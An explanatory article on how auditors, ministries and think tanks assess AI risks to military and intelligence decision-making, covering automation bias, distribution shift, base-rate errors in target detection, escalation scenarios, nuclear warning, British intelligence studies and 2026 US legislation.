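# Government and defence assessments of AI risks to national security decision-making

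## What the assessments cover and who writes them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, identify possible targets and compare plans. Auditors, ministries, universities and think tanks have assessed how this affects the decisions of commanders, analysts and political leaders. Most of this AI is machine learning, software that learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Newer assessments also cover large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, write text in reply and are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

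The assessments are mainly about decision support systems: software that sorts information, flags targets or proposes options, while a person makes the decision.

### From a sensor to a minister

American work on AI for warfighting largely concentrates on three uses, according to a passage from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, quoted by the trade news site DefenseScoop. These are recognising targets, recommending actions to operators on the battlefield and giving uncrewed vehicles more autonomy. Large militaries use software to look for targets because they collect far more pictures than their staff can look at. If a satellite photographs forty vehicles on a forest road, for example, the software compares each shape with examples that people have labelled and marks some as probable rocket launchers. A human may never look at the pictures it leaves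 unmarked. The best-known programme of this kind is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video.

The marked picture goes to an intelligence analyst, who compares it with intercepted messages, reports from informants and last month's images of the same road. Software can help by looking for patterns and anomalies that a person would miss, and a language model can summarise the reports and draft the assessment. *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, a UK government news release of April 2024, gives the main findings of a study of this stage commissioned by British intelligence bodies. The researchers concluded that AI could help analysts process data more quickly and accurately, and that not using it could undermine the value of intelligence assessments. They also found that AI could add to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work.

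The commander then reads that the vehicles are probably a rocket battalion preparing to fire. Software can now propose courses of action, and GAO's examples include where to move troops and which weapon is best placed to meet a threat. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, commanders see particular promise at the operational level of war, the planning of campaigns between single battles and national strategy, because they must combine a lot of information quickly there. The Pentagon's AI office, then called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), also launched a network of AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. It did so with Indo-Pacific Command, which runs American forces in Asia and the Pacific, and planned to deploy the first targeting agents within a year.

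Some of these proposals deserve more trust than others. A program that calculates where a rocket will land can rely on physical laws, but one that predicts whether an enemy battalion will withdraw under threat has nothing comparable. CSET's analysts point out that nobody has accurate models of human interaction in war or enough directly observed data about it, and they think no software can remove the uncertainty about what the enemy will do.

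By the time a report about the border reaches a minister, the photograph behind it may have been reduced to one sentence containing the word "likely". The minister cannot easily tell whether that word came from an analyst's judgment, a program's score or a mixture of the two. The British researchers therefore recommended extra training for ministers and the senior civil servants who advise them. A minister's staff could also ask a language model directly whether moving troops to the border would deter the neighbouring country or provoke it. This is the most ambitious use and has the least data to support it, because wars are rare and good records of them are even rarer.

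### Why a human decision does not settle the matter

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. One example is a drone that searches for radar transmitters and dives on them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists both analysing surveillance data and operating deadly autonomous weapons among the purposes on which the Defense Department has spent billions of dollars. Diplomats have argued about autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2017 without reaching a binding agreement. Decision support has drawn less attention, partly because a person still decides. American policy emphasises that person's role. Pentagon strategy documents leave decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a study by the Congressional Research Service, the research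 arm of Congress.

The assessments still raise concerns, chiefly about the information the person has to go on. In the earlier example of the commander and the forty vehicles, suppose he has four minutes to decide. He can reject the recommendation to strike, but the software chose which pictures he saw, and he cannot inspect how it arrived at its labels. If he has no other source and no time to find one, his approval adds little. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, says that a human in the loop matters only if that human can actually exercise judgment.

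In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, stresses time pressure most (Garcia, 2026). She argues that faster analysis on one side pushes its opponents to speed up too, so that both have less time to think, and that commanders may then act on a recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. She also claims that human judgment is already becoming peripheral to conflict, but her short overview offers little evidence for this. The narrower claim about time pressure is easier to defend, though it has limits. A planning staff with two days and its own reconnaissance aircraft can check a bad suggestion and reject it, so the gains that supporters expect, fewer casualties and more accurate targeting, may come at a modest risk. Much of the disagreement over decision support is therefore empirical, and concerns how often the people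 who receive the advice have the time, information and inclination to check it.

The stakes are highest in nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications and procedures used to warn of nuclear attack and to order or restrain the use of nuclear weapons. A system that mistakes a flock of birds or a rocket test for an incoming attack could give leaders a false alarm and only a few minutes to judge it. Garcia considers this the gravest danger in the field. Specialists use the term inadvertent escalation for a conflict that grows worse through error or misreading, without anyone intending it. This can happen even when no autonomous weapon is involved. International law offers little guidance here, and Garcia lists how the laws of war apply to decision support among the questions that the UN talks have left open.

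### Four terms for what goes wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. One example is using a target recogniser trained on desert photographs of one army's tanks to look for another army's tanks in a snowy forest.

Brittleness is the tendency of an AI system to fail sharply when conditions change, for example from desert to snow. A brittle recogniser may start labelling tanks as farm buildings in the snow while its confidence scores stay as high as they were in the desert, whereas a human observer usually knows when they are seeing less well. CSET, which calls such changes "context shifts", advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their units may use a system. This is sensible but hard to keep to in a war, because the enemy deliberately changes its equipment and tactics to be unfamiliar.

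In adversarial manipulation, an opponent interferes with a system's data, inputs or instructions to mislead it. For example, an army might paint a pattern on the roofs of its launchers that makes the other side's software classify them as lorries, though a person would see launchers in the same photograph. In one form, data poisoning, the opponent puts false or harmful material in the data from which a model learns, for instance by slipping mislabelled vehicle pictures into a public collection that a defence contractor is likely to use. Garcia notes that a system can perform well in controlled tests and still behave unpredictably when given manipulated inputs. Ordinary tests can miss this weakness because the testers do not try to fool the system.

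Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An air-defence officer whose screen labels an aircraft hostile may fire on it even though its height and speed fit an airliner. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of CSET said that service members need to recognise when it is inappropriate to hand a decision to a machine, instead of defaulting to its judgment. Language models may make that harder. CSET's analysts warn that they can present wrong information confidently and invent a justification for it, which makes users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. Automation bias also means an opponent gains more from manipulating a system, because its users are less likely to check the output.

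### The bodies that write assessments

GAO has the strongest formal access of any outside body in the United States. Congress funds it and requests much of its work. Members requested GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), and a provision in a Senate report led to its October 2026 review of military AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Federal law gives GAO's auditors a right to agencies' records, but the October review depended heavily on what officials told them. The auditors surveyed officials about ten selected AI projects out of more than 300. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) still calls this "a rare look inside". Auditors also tend to ask managerial questions, such as whether an office has enough staff or has followed its guidelines. They rarely test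 for themselves whether an AI program can do its task, such as recognising a tank.

Defence ministries pay for their own assessments and have full access, including to classified trials, but they also want the systems they are assessing. Their work includes test and evaluation, the official checks on whether a military system works as required before and after it reaches the troops. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the department would treat barriers in test and evaluation, among other areas, as "operational risks", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He set up a team with the power to waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. Speed can be a legitimate military need, but a ministry under orders to move fast has less motive to publish reasons for delay.

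The documents use both "Department of Defense" and "Department of War" for the same American department. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title under an executive order of 5 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The House of Representatives passed a defence bill in July 2026 that would make the title official, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

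The department's AI office, the CDAO, dates from December 2021. It became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name reflects a change of terminology that President Trump ordered across federal agencies in September, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports the department's assurance that existing programmes will continue. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging the renamed office to share more with the public, as its predecessor used to.

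Intelligence agencies sometimes pay outsiders to study them. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the prime minister and other senior ministers, commissioned the British study of 2024 together with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wrote it. An agency that commissions a study can give researchers access, but it also chooses the question. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, welcomed the result by saying that Britain must continue to exploit AI. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the researchers did report that AI brings new uncertainties, but a study commissioned by two agencies that already use AI was unlikely to recommend giving it up.

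University centres and think tanks have less access to the systems. CSET began in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker with a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, prepared a wider report on AI and global security with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of powerful AI. Garcia wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that publishes an annual report to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. These authors can criticise a ministry without its permission, but most of them work from public documents, interviews and published research, and Garcia observes that states closely guard their AI capabilities. Their funders also have views, and a foundation that exists to warn of catastrophe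 will tend to publish warnings.

### Why the evidence differs in strength

An engineer can show by reasoning alone that a target recogniser could mistake a decoy for a launcher, but not how often it would. Interviews and surveys add what people inside the system have noticed and are willing to tell a stranger. Audits also draw on documents, so they are good at finding missing staff and skipped procedures, but they are worse at finding faults in the software. GAO's ten selected projects cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the other three hundred or so.

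Researchers can isolate the effect of AI advice by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of officers and withholding it from the rest, but the participants know that no lives are at risk. Researchers can also run a simulated crisis with language models hundreds of times and count how often it ends in war, though every run uses an invented scenario. Tests of deliberate manipulation show that an attack works for the testers, who may have had easier access to the system than an enemy would. Reports from actual wars avoid these artificial settings, but they usually come from governments, manufacturers or critics with something at stake, and lack logs of what the screen displayed and what the operator did next. Outsiders have even less direct evidence about China's military AI, and rely largely on journals, purchasing records and foreign governments' estimates.

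The Federation of American Scientists' briefing identifies a weakness in much of this material, which is that existing tests often fail to capture how systems perform in adversarial, fast-changing or high-stakes settings. War is all three. The briefing adds that AI changes faster than evidence about its performance accumulates. A careful experiment with a language model from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to the model a ministry buys in 2026, which could have lost the old fault or acquired a less visible one. Findings about automation bias should stay relevant for longer because they concern the officers who use the system, although a more persuasive system could change their behaviour too.

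## How technical failures could reach a commander or minister

Some assessments start with how machine learning works and trace how a commander or minister might act on its mistakes. This requires no access to classified systems, and much of the argument rests on arithmetic that anyone can check.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose that software picks out 10,000 objects in satellite images of a border region, mostly lorries, barns and tractors. Only 100 of them are missile launchers. A detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. An analyst who hears these figures may assume that each alert has a 90 percent chance of showing a launcher, but the real chance is about 15 percent, because only 90 of the 585 alerts are launchers and the other 495 are false alarms.

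The cause is that launchers are rare. There are 99 harmless objects for each launcher, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more alerts than a high success rate on the launchers. Statisticians call the share of launchers in the whole collection the base rate. If b is the base rate, d the share of launchers that the detector finds and f the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

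share of alerts that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If 1 percent of the pictures show launchers, 15 percent of the detector's alerts are right. If half of them do, 95 percent of its alerts are right, and a manufacturer who tested the detector on such a collection could truthfully advertise that figure.

The detector was trained only on summer pictures, so its inputs change in winter, a problem called distribution shift. Suppose it now finds 60 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the non-launchers.

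| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 | 60 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alerts | 495 | 990 |
| All alerts | 585 | 1,050 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 6% |

The total number of alerts is the figure most likely to reach a senior official. It has risen by almost 80 percent although no launcher has moved, and on a weekly chart that looks like an enemy build-up. Meanwhile, the detector misses four times as many real launchers as before. The screen may not show either change. Someone has to check a sample of the alerts and a sample of the unmarked pictures against another source to notice them.

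Engineers can reduce false alerts by making the software require more evidence before flagging an object, but it will then miss more launchers. If the stricter setting flags 1 percent of harmless objects and finds 60 percent of launchers in summer, the analyst gets 159 alerts, of which 38 percent are right, and 40 launchers go unmarked. An officer choosing strike targets might prefer that setting, but one protecting a city from missiles probably would not. More generally, according to a 2023 CSET report, existing techniques for making AI more robust tend to reduce performance and can worsen one problem while solving another.

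Even the 15 percent detector is useful to an analyst who understands it, because she can look at 585 pictures instead of 10,000 and still find 90 of the 100 launchers. Problems arise when someone more senior treats an alert as a confirmed launcher.

### CSET's framework for commanders

In April 2025 CSET published a framework that commanders can use to judge when to rely on a decision support system. It covers the system's scope, its data, and how people and software work together.

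A system's scope is the job it is supposed to do, and the launcher detector's scope is clear. CSET's analysts worry more about flexible systems with no well-defined use or guardrails, because these can confuse their operators and invite misuse. A staff officer with a chat assistant might ask it how many launchers are near the border, then why they moved there, then whether the enemy will attack. The answers will seem equally fluent, but images can support only the first.

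A system's training data may not support its conclusions. CSET's analysts note that data about human behaviour are a particular problem because behaviour varies between groups. Sensor placement and enemy deception also skew military data, as does who posts on social media when that is a source. If satellites pass over open plains more often than forests, for example, a system trained to detect launchers will learn mostly what they look like on plains, and an enemy who knows this will hide them in forests. A language model may have learned from thousands of books about the crises of 1914 and 1962, but those books describe only two crises. Where data are this thin, CSET's analysts think traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable because they draw on a richer understanding of the context.

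The last part of the framework treats the person and the software as a single system, with strengths and limits of its own. Its weak points include automation bias, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes) and recency bias (giving too much weight to the latest information). An analyst who expects an invasion will probably accept more of the 585 alerts than a colleague who does not. Organisations can also make mistakes. A headquarters may rely on software because it seems easy to use, and CSET's analysts expect this to lead to poor decisions above all in extreme situations, when leaders accept more risk. The situation would be worse if the headquarters had also moved its picture analysts to other work, because nobody would be left to check the alerts in winter.

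CSET's advice to authorise a system only for a set time, place and context comes with four further recommendations and a reminder that units should be ready to adjust the software's settings as conditions change:

- Units should train operators thoroughly, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination to qualify.
- Units should go through regular certification and share performance figures with data scientists and operations analysts.
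- Each unit should have a Responsible AI Officer, who would pass on new information and report mishaps to a higher authority, much as safety officers do.
- That officer should also record flaws in the system and mistakes by its users.

Training alone would not have caught the winter failure, because even an officer who fully understands base rates cannot tell from the screen that the error rates have changed. Regular certification could have caught it if the unit had used recent pictures and checked them against another source. This is easy enough in peacetime, but in a war the unit that most needs a new check has the fewest aircraft and analysts to spare for it.

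### From a false report to a real crisis

The 2023 CSET report examines how such failures could combine with strategic pressure and human weaknesses to worsen a crisis between states. It treats some failures as unavoidable, because AI systems make predictions from patterns in data and always have some chance of behaving unexpectedly.

Accidental escalation happens when an operation has effects its planners did not foresee, either because it relies on AI or because it interferes with the other side's AI. For instance, an army might disable the software that schedules its opponent's supply trains without knowing that the air-defence network runs on the same computers. The opponent's radar screens go dark, and its generals conclude that bombers are on the way.

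Inadvertent escalation begins with bad information, which CSET says can enter the decision process because a system is insecure, inadequately trained, or applied to the wrong type of problem. The launcher detector illustrates how escalation might follow. In a hypothetical dispute between two neighbouring countries, snow arrives and the count of probable launchers rises from 585 to 1,050. The analysts have time to check fifty, so they choose the ones with the highest scores. Many of these turn out to be real, which reassures the analysts about the other thousand. They report that launchers near the border have probably increased sharply. Planning software uses the new count and ranks moving missile batteries forward above waiting. The minister reads only a one-sentence summary and the recommendation, and orders the move as a precaution.

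The neighbouring government sees that the batteries have moved. It does not know that a false count led to the order, so it suspects an attack and sends its own launchers to the border. The next report to the minister again describes more launchers, and this time it is accurate. The original mistake is now very hard to find because events appear to have confirmed it.

A reconnaissance flight or a telephone call to the neighbour could have stopped this at almost any stage. CSET recommends measures that would make such a check more likely. It wants militaries to set requirements for AI used in decision-making, such as measures of confidence and safeguards that detect tampering. It also recommends that they use AI for narrow questions that suit it, leave the interpretation of an adversary's intent to people, and consider ruling out AI in some areas. Senior decision-makers should take part in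 development and testing as much as possible, it says, so that they can recognise a failure. A minister who had watched the detector fail in a winter trial might well ask when the pictures were taken. But ministers are busy and often change jobs, and the one who attended the trial may have left office before the crisis.

CSET describes a dilemma in which leaders turn to AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield, the enemy's intentions and their own ability to withstand an attack, but then face new uncertainty about when the AI will fail.

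### When a government discovers tampering

The remaining path in CSET's report leads to deliberate escalation, and it can begin without any visible software error. Suppose technicians find altered files in the program that directs a country's air defences. They cannot tell how long ago the intruder got in or whether he reached other systems. The intruder may only have wanted to read the data, but the same access would let him switch the defences off at the start of a war. CSET argues that such a discovery could make leaders doubt whether critical capabilities are reliable or would survive an attack, and that if conflict already seems imminent, this doubt could push them to escalate on purpose.

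Some invented numbers illustrate the pressure to strike first. Suppose a leader rates her loss at 60 if she strikes first, 70 if she is attacked and her defences work, 100 if she is attacked and they fail, and zero if there is peace. While she trusts the defences, striking first makes sense to her only if she thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 86 percent (60 ÷ 70). After the discovery she gives the defences an even chance of working, so her average loss from an attack rises to 85 and the threshold drops to 71 percent (60 ÷ 85). If she believed an attack was 75 percent likely, she would have waited before the discovery but would strike after it. The discovery may also raise her estimate of the chance of attack, since tampering with air defences looks like preparation for war.

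Discovering the tampering would not push every leader towards striking first. A leader who thinks war only 5 percent likely is far below both thresholds, so she would respond with an investigation and a diplomatic protest. She might also come to doubt the missiles she would fire. If that raised the expected loss from striking first to 80, the threshold would rise to 94 percent and the discovery would make her more cautious. CSET's argument therefore applies best when the tampering affects a country's defences or the survival of its forces, but leaves its leaders confident that they can still attack.

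A CSET paper recommends that the United States commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant, and encourage China to take similar precautions. It also suggests that the United States publicly explain the safeguards on its own systems and work with other countries on shared technical safeguards. Restraint of this kind is hard to verify, because an intruder who only wants to spy leaves much the same traces as one preparing an attack. It would also mean giving up a valuable source of intelligence.

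### Nuclear warning and command

The same reasoning applies to nuclear command and control, where AI could interpret radar and satellite data, combine them into an assessment, propose targets or help to transmit orders. False warnings are older than modern AI. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a first strike and partly because ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had relied on information from outside the satellite system, which had given the warning its highest level of confidence.

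How much a leader should believe such a warning depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and gives one false alarm every two years, which is roughly a 1 percent chance in any week. An alarm then has about a 9 percent chance of being real if the leader had put the chance of an attack that week at 1 in 1,000, and about a 92 percent chance if she had put it at 1 in 10.

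Her earlier estimate comes from intelligence reports, and AI may have shaped those reports. The false report of a build-up on the border could raise her estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 before any alarm sounds, and the same alarm would then seem almost certainly true. A rule that kept AI out of both the warning centre and the launch decision would not prevent this, because the error entered through a routine report about ordinary missiles.

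### What governments have promised

Government promises have mostly concerned the last step, the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Pentagon policy already rules out removing people from decisions on the use of these weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control of such decisions, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

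Presidents Trump and Xi reached that understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It appears to cover more than nuclear weapons, but its terms are vague. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He also said that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself, a much weaker requirement, since most military decisions do not involve major operations. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, Centrum.cz reports, and did not mention limits on particular military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

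In the United States, a Senate committee has tried to put the nuclear promise into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the use of AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban does not cover choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed to prohibit in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), introduced on 2 June.

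So even if the clause became law, AI could still help to warn of an attack, assess it and select targets in response. One argument for allowing these uses is that warning systems have relied on automatic processing for decades, which makes it hard to say where a ban on AI would begin. A wide ban could also exclude software that might have recognised the reflected sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm. But if a president had ten minutes to choose from three strike options, the software and its operators would already have selected those three.

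Other parts of the draft address the earlier stages more directly. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the department keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", but according to Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from existing Pentagon policy. The phrase has never been clearly defined, though the new requirements make it more specific. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as the committee's first attempt to regulate in this area. The same committee urged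 the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Senate Democrats then blocked the bill on 14 July in protest at the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026), and its supporters withdrew the motion to begin debate on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). By early December, congressional leaders were reconciling the House and Senate versions. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they expected to release the final text within days, and that Congress has passed the annual bill every year for half a century. Passage therefore looked likely, but the launch clause could still change or be removed before the text appeared.

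### The case that AI could reduce error and buy time

Even without AI, people make terrible mistakes in crises. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the ship's computer system correctly recorded that it was climbing. Supporters of decision support can reasonably ask whether software that flagged the contradiction would have saved the aircraft.

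Adding a second AI detector could make the alerts much more reliable. If it used radar pictures instead of photographs and examined the 585 summer alerts with the same error rates, it would keep 81 of the 90 real launchers and only about 25 of the 495 false alerts. Roughly 77 percent of the remaining alerts would then be right, up from 15 percent. This improvement depends on the two detectors making their mistakes independently. If both had learned from pictures of the same training ground, or an opponent had built decoys that deceive both, the second would mostly repeat the errors of the first.

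AI could also give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. If staff need ten minutes to reconcile satellite and radar data, and software can do it in one, the president has nine more minutes to call the other capital or wait for another radar to confirm the warning.

It is much less clear whether leaders would spend the time this way, and optimists and pessimists probably differ mainly on this point. Military organisations usually want speed so they can act sooner. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, praised the AI tools in use against Iran because they help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to MeriTalk. He added that people remain responsible for decisions on the use of force. But if both sides try to decide faster than the other can react,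 neither gains time to think, which is Garcia's worry about competition in speed. To keep the nine minutes for deliberation, a government would need a rule or habit that holds even when its generals are urging it to act.

The benefits look most convincing where software gives a second opinion on a warning people would have received anyway, especially if its job is to find reasons for doubt, and weakest where software supplies the only evidence. CSET's proposal to confine AI to narrow questions is compatible with both points and does not reject the use of AI in military decisions.

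### How likely the paths are

None of this reasoning gives the probability of a war, and the border story would be just as coherent whether that probability was high or low. The story needs at least five things to happen: the detector fails unnoticed, the analysts pass on the false count, the minister moves the batteries, the neighbour mistakes this for preparation to attack, and the neighbour's response starts fighting that neither side can stop. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened, war follows about a third of the time. At 50 percent each, it follows about 3 percent of the time, and at 10 percent each, once in 100,000 times.

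Each step added to a scenario makes it more vivid and easier to believe, but also less likely, because one more thing has to happen. In a real crisis, however, several steps could become more likely together, because frightened people check less and suspect more. Multiplying probabilities estimated in calm times would then understate the danger. There may also be paths to war that nobody has thought of, including some that AI would close off.

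Claiming that AI makes war more likely also requires a comparison with decision-making without AI. Ministers acted on bad intelligence long before AI launcher detectors existed, and an overworked analyst searching 10,000 pictures by hand would miss some launchers and mistake barns for others. CSET's scenarios describe ways AI could do harm but include no estimate of how often staffs that do not use it make comparable mistakes.

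The scenarios can show where a check would interrupt a chain of errors, whether that chain is common or rare. Re-examining two hundred randomly chosen winter pictures takes an analyst a few hours, and it is worth doing even if the detector is unlikely to have failed.

Better estimates would need records of actual failures and near misses. CSET's Responsible AI Officers would keep such records in their own units. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would set up a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository, like the launch clause, depends on the unfinished bill.

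## What intelligence officials and security practitioners say when asked

Few records of near misses are public, so researchers have also asked the people who would act on AI output what they think of it. These people's answers are least reliable when they predict how they would behave in a crisis.

### What British officials told the Turing Institute

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a British study, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) examined how analysts should tell ministers and senior officials that a conclusion rests partly on AI. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other government officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion of an invented crisis, with 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies.

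Many of the interviewees' complaints were about how much they have to read. They said lack of time already forces them to concentrate on the sources they think most relevant, and that they make too little use of public information. They wanted software to sort incoming reports, summarise long documents and alert them when a source's reporting looked abnormal. Some also wanted it to generate arguments against a draft assessment, or to check how accurate past judgments had been. One said that without AI tools the growing volume of data could lead to "intelligence failure".

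Hughes and colleagues largely agree. British standards require an assessment to draw on all available and relevant information, so they argue that an analyst who leaves a useful AI tool unused risks breaking those standards. They say this applies only if someone has first shown that the tool provides insights other methods cannot. They did not test any tools themselves, so their study does not show whether a particular product meets this condition.

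Intelligence officials and security practitioners also say that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work. Errors can accumulate when agencies connect several models in a chain. For example, one model might transcribe an intercepted phone call, a second translate it, a third summarise it and a fourth rate the threat. If each model is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 81 percent of the time. The analyst may see only the confidence score for the last step.

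Models can also reinforce their own mistakes. If a model predicts smuggling at one port, the agency collects more reports from that port, and the model's confidence in that prediction rises while another port gets no attention. Hughes and colleagues compare this to searching the same haystack over and over. Distribution shift also makes models less accurate over time. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Vela and colleagues, who found this decline in 91 percent of the cases they examined.

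Human habits can add to these errors by making decision-makers too alarmed or too dismissive. A minister whose first report is an AI-based warning of an imminent attack may stay alarmed after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. Another may ignore a sound warning because newspapers have just covered the failure of an unrelated AI system.

In the tabletop exercise on election security, the researchers gave the officials invented results from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and watched how they used them. The officials examined these results much more critically than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and a minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the system. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used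 its output to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes action.

Respondents were more willing to trust AI when a source that did not use AI agreed with it, which is sensible if that source is independent. Suppose a classifier flags a hundred social media accounts that are spreading a false story about polling stations. An analyst reads fifty of them and agrees that they look coordinated. Her agreement is weak confirmation, because she read only accounts the software had picked and knew why it had picked them. An informant who described the same campaign without having heard of the software would provide much better confirmation. Hughes and colleagues also warn that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the software saved.

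Technical knowledge varied widely among the 16 officials. Those who understood AI led the conversation, and parts of it left the others out. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." In a real emergency, the most senior person in the room might be the one who follows the discussion least. The participants thought it essential to have a technical expert present to answer questions.

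British ministers are normally expected to take the confidence ratings in a finished intelligence report at face value, and one interviewee said that a report which requires any skill of its reader "has gone wrong". Hughes and colleagues think AI may still require ministers to have some basic technical understanding. They cite evidence given to the Covid-19 public inquiry that Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, struggled to understand statistics and graphs from his scientific advisers.

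The officials' scepticism in the exercise is weak evidence of how they behave at work. They knew researchers were watching them, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed their behaviour. They also knew the material came from AI, which they might not learn from a routine report. The study left out adversarial manipulation, a large gap for a scenario about elections, because anyone running a covert campaign has a strong motive to fool the classifier. It also excluded battlefield decisions and AI-based intelligence from allies outside the British agencies.

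### Why a score of 0.9 does not mean "highly likely"

British analysts have used a common vocabulary for uncertainty since the intelligence failures before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2004 a review led by Lord Butler found that several key judgments about Iraq's weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence. In response, the government created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) to set standards for analysts. The profession now has more than 1,700 members across government, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

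PHIA's probability scale, called the Probability Yardstick, gives seven expressions an approximate numerical meaning. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists them as follows:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
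| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts express likelihood in words because most of their judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. A machine-learning model produces figures, usually scores between 0 and 1. An analyst who looks up a score of 0.9 in the table might conclude that the matter is "highly likely", and she could be badly wrong.

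A classifier scores social media accounts for signs that a foreign government runs them. Its makers tested it on 4,000 accounts, half of them state-run. It gave a score of 0.9 to 180 state-run accounts and 20 ordinary ones. Since 90 percent of the accounts with that score in the test were state-run, the makers can fairly say that 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that an account is state-run.

During an election, analysts run the classifier on 100,000 accounts, of which 2,000 are state-run. It performs exactly as it did in the test. It again gives a score of 0.9 to 180 state-run accounts, but now also to 980 of the 98,000 ordinary ones. An account with that score now has about a 16 percent chance of being state-run (180 out of 1,160), which is "highly unlikely" on the scale.

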